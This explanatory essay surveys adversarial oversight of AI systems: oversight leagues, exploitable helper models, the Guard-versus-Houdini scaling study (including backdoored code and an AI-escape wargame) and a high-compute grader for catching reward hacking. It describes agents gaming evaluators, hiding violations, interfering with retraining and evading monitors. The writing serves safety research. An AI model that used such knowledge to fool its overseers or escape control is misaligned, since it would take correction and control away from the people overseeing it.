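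Contrastive dreaming looks for behaviour that the evaluator is badly wrong to rate as good. If developers alter a picture to maximise an image classifier's confidence that it shows a dog, they may get a mass of dog-like features that resembles no real dog. In an oversight league, the evaluator would learn to reject behaviour that similarly scores highly without being good, before the agent could discover it.

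Bricman does not expect the players to cooperate against the developers, because the contest is zero-sum and the evaluator must also match examples of behaviour people want. This reasoning depends on the evaluator pursuing the objective its developers gave it.

### Objections to oversight leagues

A commenter objected that evaluators' ability to resist gaming may not lie on a single scale. For example, an agent that can game a very strong evaluator could fail against a very weak one whose only rule is to reject any agent with exactly that agent's code. Almost every other agent could game the weak evaluator. Bricman agreed that the single scale was probably the most fragile assumption, but wondered whether a league would ever produce such an evaluator.

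The Go experiments show that the problem occurs in practice. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs can beat the original adversary, and that adversary beat KataGo, so no single ranking of the three fits these results. An evaluator could therefore improve against every opponent in its league and still lose to an agent with an unfamiliar strategy, but a generally weaker evaluator might succeed if it specialised in the right skill.

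Another objection is that many evaluators could fit the same initial examples. Suppose people train an evaluator on good examples, in which a delivery robot waits on the pavement, and bad examples, in which the robot is in front of a moving car. The evaluator could learn that the robot must never enter the road, or just that it must never enter when a car is close. Only the first rule forbids the robot from entering an empty road just before a blind bend. More bad examples from the agent would help only if somebody labelled them correctly.

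Bricman replied that the agent would supply increasingly subtle bad examples, which should narrow the possibilities, but was unsure whether this process would fully capture what people want. Evidence from generative adversarial networks is mixed, since their images become much more realistic during training but often retain visible flaws. Bricman also considered letting the evaluator ask people for more examples of good behaviour. A strict ban makes the task easier because the evaluator has to learn the boundary of only one behaviour instead of all of human values, but developers still have to specify that boundary.

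The alignment problem may also have moved from the agent to the evaluator. Bricman responds by dividing it into two parts. Developers first train the agent to satisfy the evaluator, which should be feasible because the evaluator runs on a computer and can score as many attempts as necessary. They then bring the evaluator closer to what people want, using human examples of good behaviour and the agent's examples of bad behaviour.

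This division is useful if recognising forbidden behaviour is easier than building an agent that avoids it. But the first part is harder than it sounds, because an agent can satisfy an evaluator by exploiting its mistakes. The second part still requires a reliable source of correct labels, and making the league's players more capable does not provide one.

Assumptions about how quickly the agent and overseer improve are also open to question. Beigi and colleagues needed several measures to keep their Hacker and Auditor close enough in ability to learn from each other. In Road Runner, the agent's lead over its Blocker was temporary because people could see the deaths and retrain the Blocker. An agent that could hide its violations or interfere with retraining might keep its lead.

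### Helper models as targets

FAR.AI's argument applies to any helper, meaning a model that developers use to train or check another model (the main system). The danger depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and has an incentive to do so. Its ability to exploit the helper depends on its computing power and whether it can query the helper or read the helper's parameters. Its incentive is greatest when the helper supplies its reward, as a detector does.

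*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* therefore rates the risk as high for learned reward models and for overseers that use debate or similar methods to judge the main system. It rates the risk as medium for a version of iterated amplification based on imitation, and as low to medium for tools that only test or inspect a system. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements.

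A helper that only inspects the finished system can still influence training indirectly. If an expensive system fails a check, developers will probably adjust the training and try again rather than discard it, which gives the system another chance to pass for the wrong reasons. If a check wrongly passes an unacceptable system 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten unacceptable systems passes.

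An agent does not need to be sophisticated to exploit its overseer. An adversary that began with random play learned to beat the Go program KataGo decisively with as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% when KataGo had an added defence. An overseer that keeps learning can correct its mistakes, but only if people notice them in time. People can also be fooled, as happened when a simulated robot appeared to grasp an object without doing so.

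In 2023, FAR.AI researchers estimated a 20% chance that AI systems would become robust enough to prevent catastrophic exploitation before transformative AI arrived, a 45% chance that this would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never happen. Cryptography is one hopeful precedent, since attackers repeatedly broke codes for decades before designers produced ones that have so far withstood them. But the researchers were more enthusiastic about methods that would remain safe even when a helper model failed. In adversarial oversight, developers should therefore not rely on the same detector both to train an agent and to certify the result.

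### Contests between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker model could oversee a stronger one. They used 14 language models and had them play four games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini from evading oversight:

- **Mafia:** Five villagers, who are the Guards, try to identify a hidden opponent before it eliminates too many of them.
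- **Debate:** Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard decides which answer is correct.
- **Backdoor Code:** Houdini alters a program so that it passes its usual tests but fails on one chosen input, and the Guard tries to detect the alteration.
- **Wargames:** Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, the Guard plays its monitor, and another model decides what happens.

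Each model received separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_H is Houdini's rating and E_G is the Guard's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model can play as well as possible. Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but Houdinis gained more in Backdoor Code. The stronger Houdinis were better at making alterations that worked, but no better at hiding them.

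A weak Guard may do better by overseeing a strong model through a chain of intermediate ones. It first checks a slightly stronger model, which then serves as the Guard for a stronger one still. Suppose that a Guard's game rating is 400 points higher than a Houdini's when they have equal general ability, and that both ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability. If the final Houdini is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 400 points each succeed half the time, so the whole chain succeeds 25% of the time. Four steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, which raises the chain's success rate to 33%. Splitting the same gap into five steps would slightly lower that rate because every step has to succeed.

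Engels and colleagues estimated that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. A summary of the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success rates fall quickly as the gap widens, nearing zero at around 1,000 points.

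These estimates go beyond what the researchers observed. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so even the 400-point gap is wider than the whole range. The researchers tested single games and calculated the results of the chains by assuming each step was independent. A mistake that one Guard passed on to the next could make a real chain less reliable. The Houdinis were also following instructions to evade oversight, and reinforcement learning might make them better at evading it.

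The results suggest that an overseer's chances depend heavily on the task as well as the difference in ability. Developers should look for tasks that favour the Guard from the start and in which greater ability helps Guards more than Houdinis. They can also train the overseer for its job. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes work at the research organisation Transluce to train specialised oversight agents on large amounts of safety data, so that oversight can keep pace with more capable systems. Engels and colleagues used general-purpose models, so their figures do not show how much such training could help.

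### Adversarial training that grows with the agent

Stephen McAleer argues that developers need to use more computing power for oversight as they use more for reinforcement learning. Brown (2025) presented this case on McAleer's behalf in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* and pointed out where the two disagreed.

McAleer thinks agents trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning are more goal-directed and harder to align than earlier language models. A little safety training at the end would not be enough, because the agent might recognise it and behave differently elsewhere. Small, trusted monitors would not be enough either, because a sufficiently capable agent could outsmart them.

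McAleer's main proposal is to train a powerful grader in a zero-sum game against a generator. The generator produces transcripts meant to fool the grader, and the grader learns to distinguish reward hacking from honest work. Developers would then use the grader throughout the agent's reinforcement learning and to monitor the finished agent. The Hacker and Auditor are a small example of this approach. McAleer would use much more computing power, and would also study deliberately misaligned models to find out what causes misalignment.

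Brown agrees that greater capability makes alignment harder and that a little safety training at the end is not enough. But he sees reward hacking in these agents as a larger version of a familiar problem, and thinks a weaker model may be able to monitor a stronger one because monitoring is easier than doing the task. Results from the oversight games partly support both sides. Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did in three games, but Houdinis gained more in Backdoor Code, the game closest to checking an agent's programming work.

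Even with more computing power, the generator and grader can train against each other only if something independent determines whether the grader was fooled. Developers would have to train the grader on cases with a known answer and hope that it also worked on cases without one, which include many kinds of deception. Brown identifies this as a limitation of the proposal.
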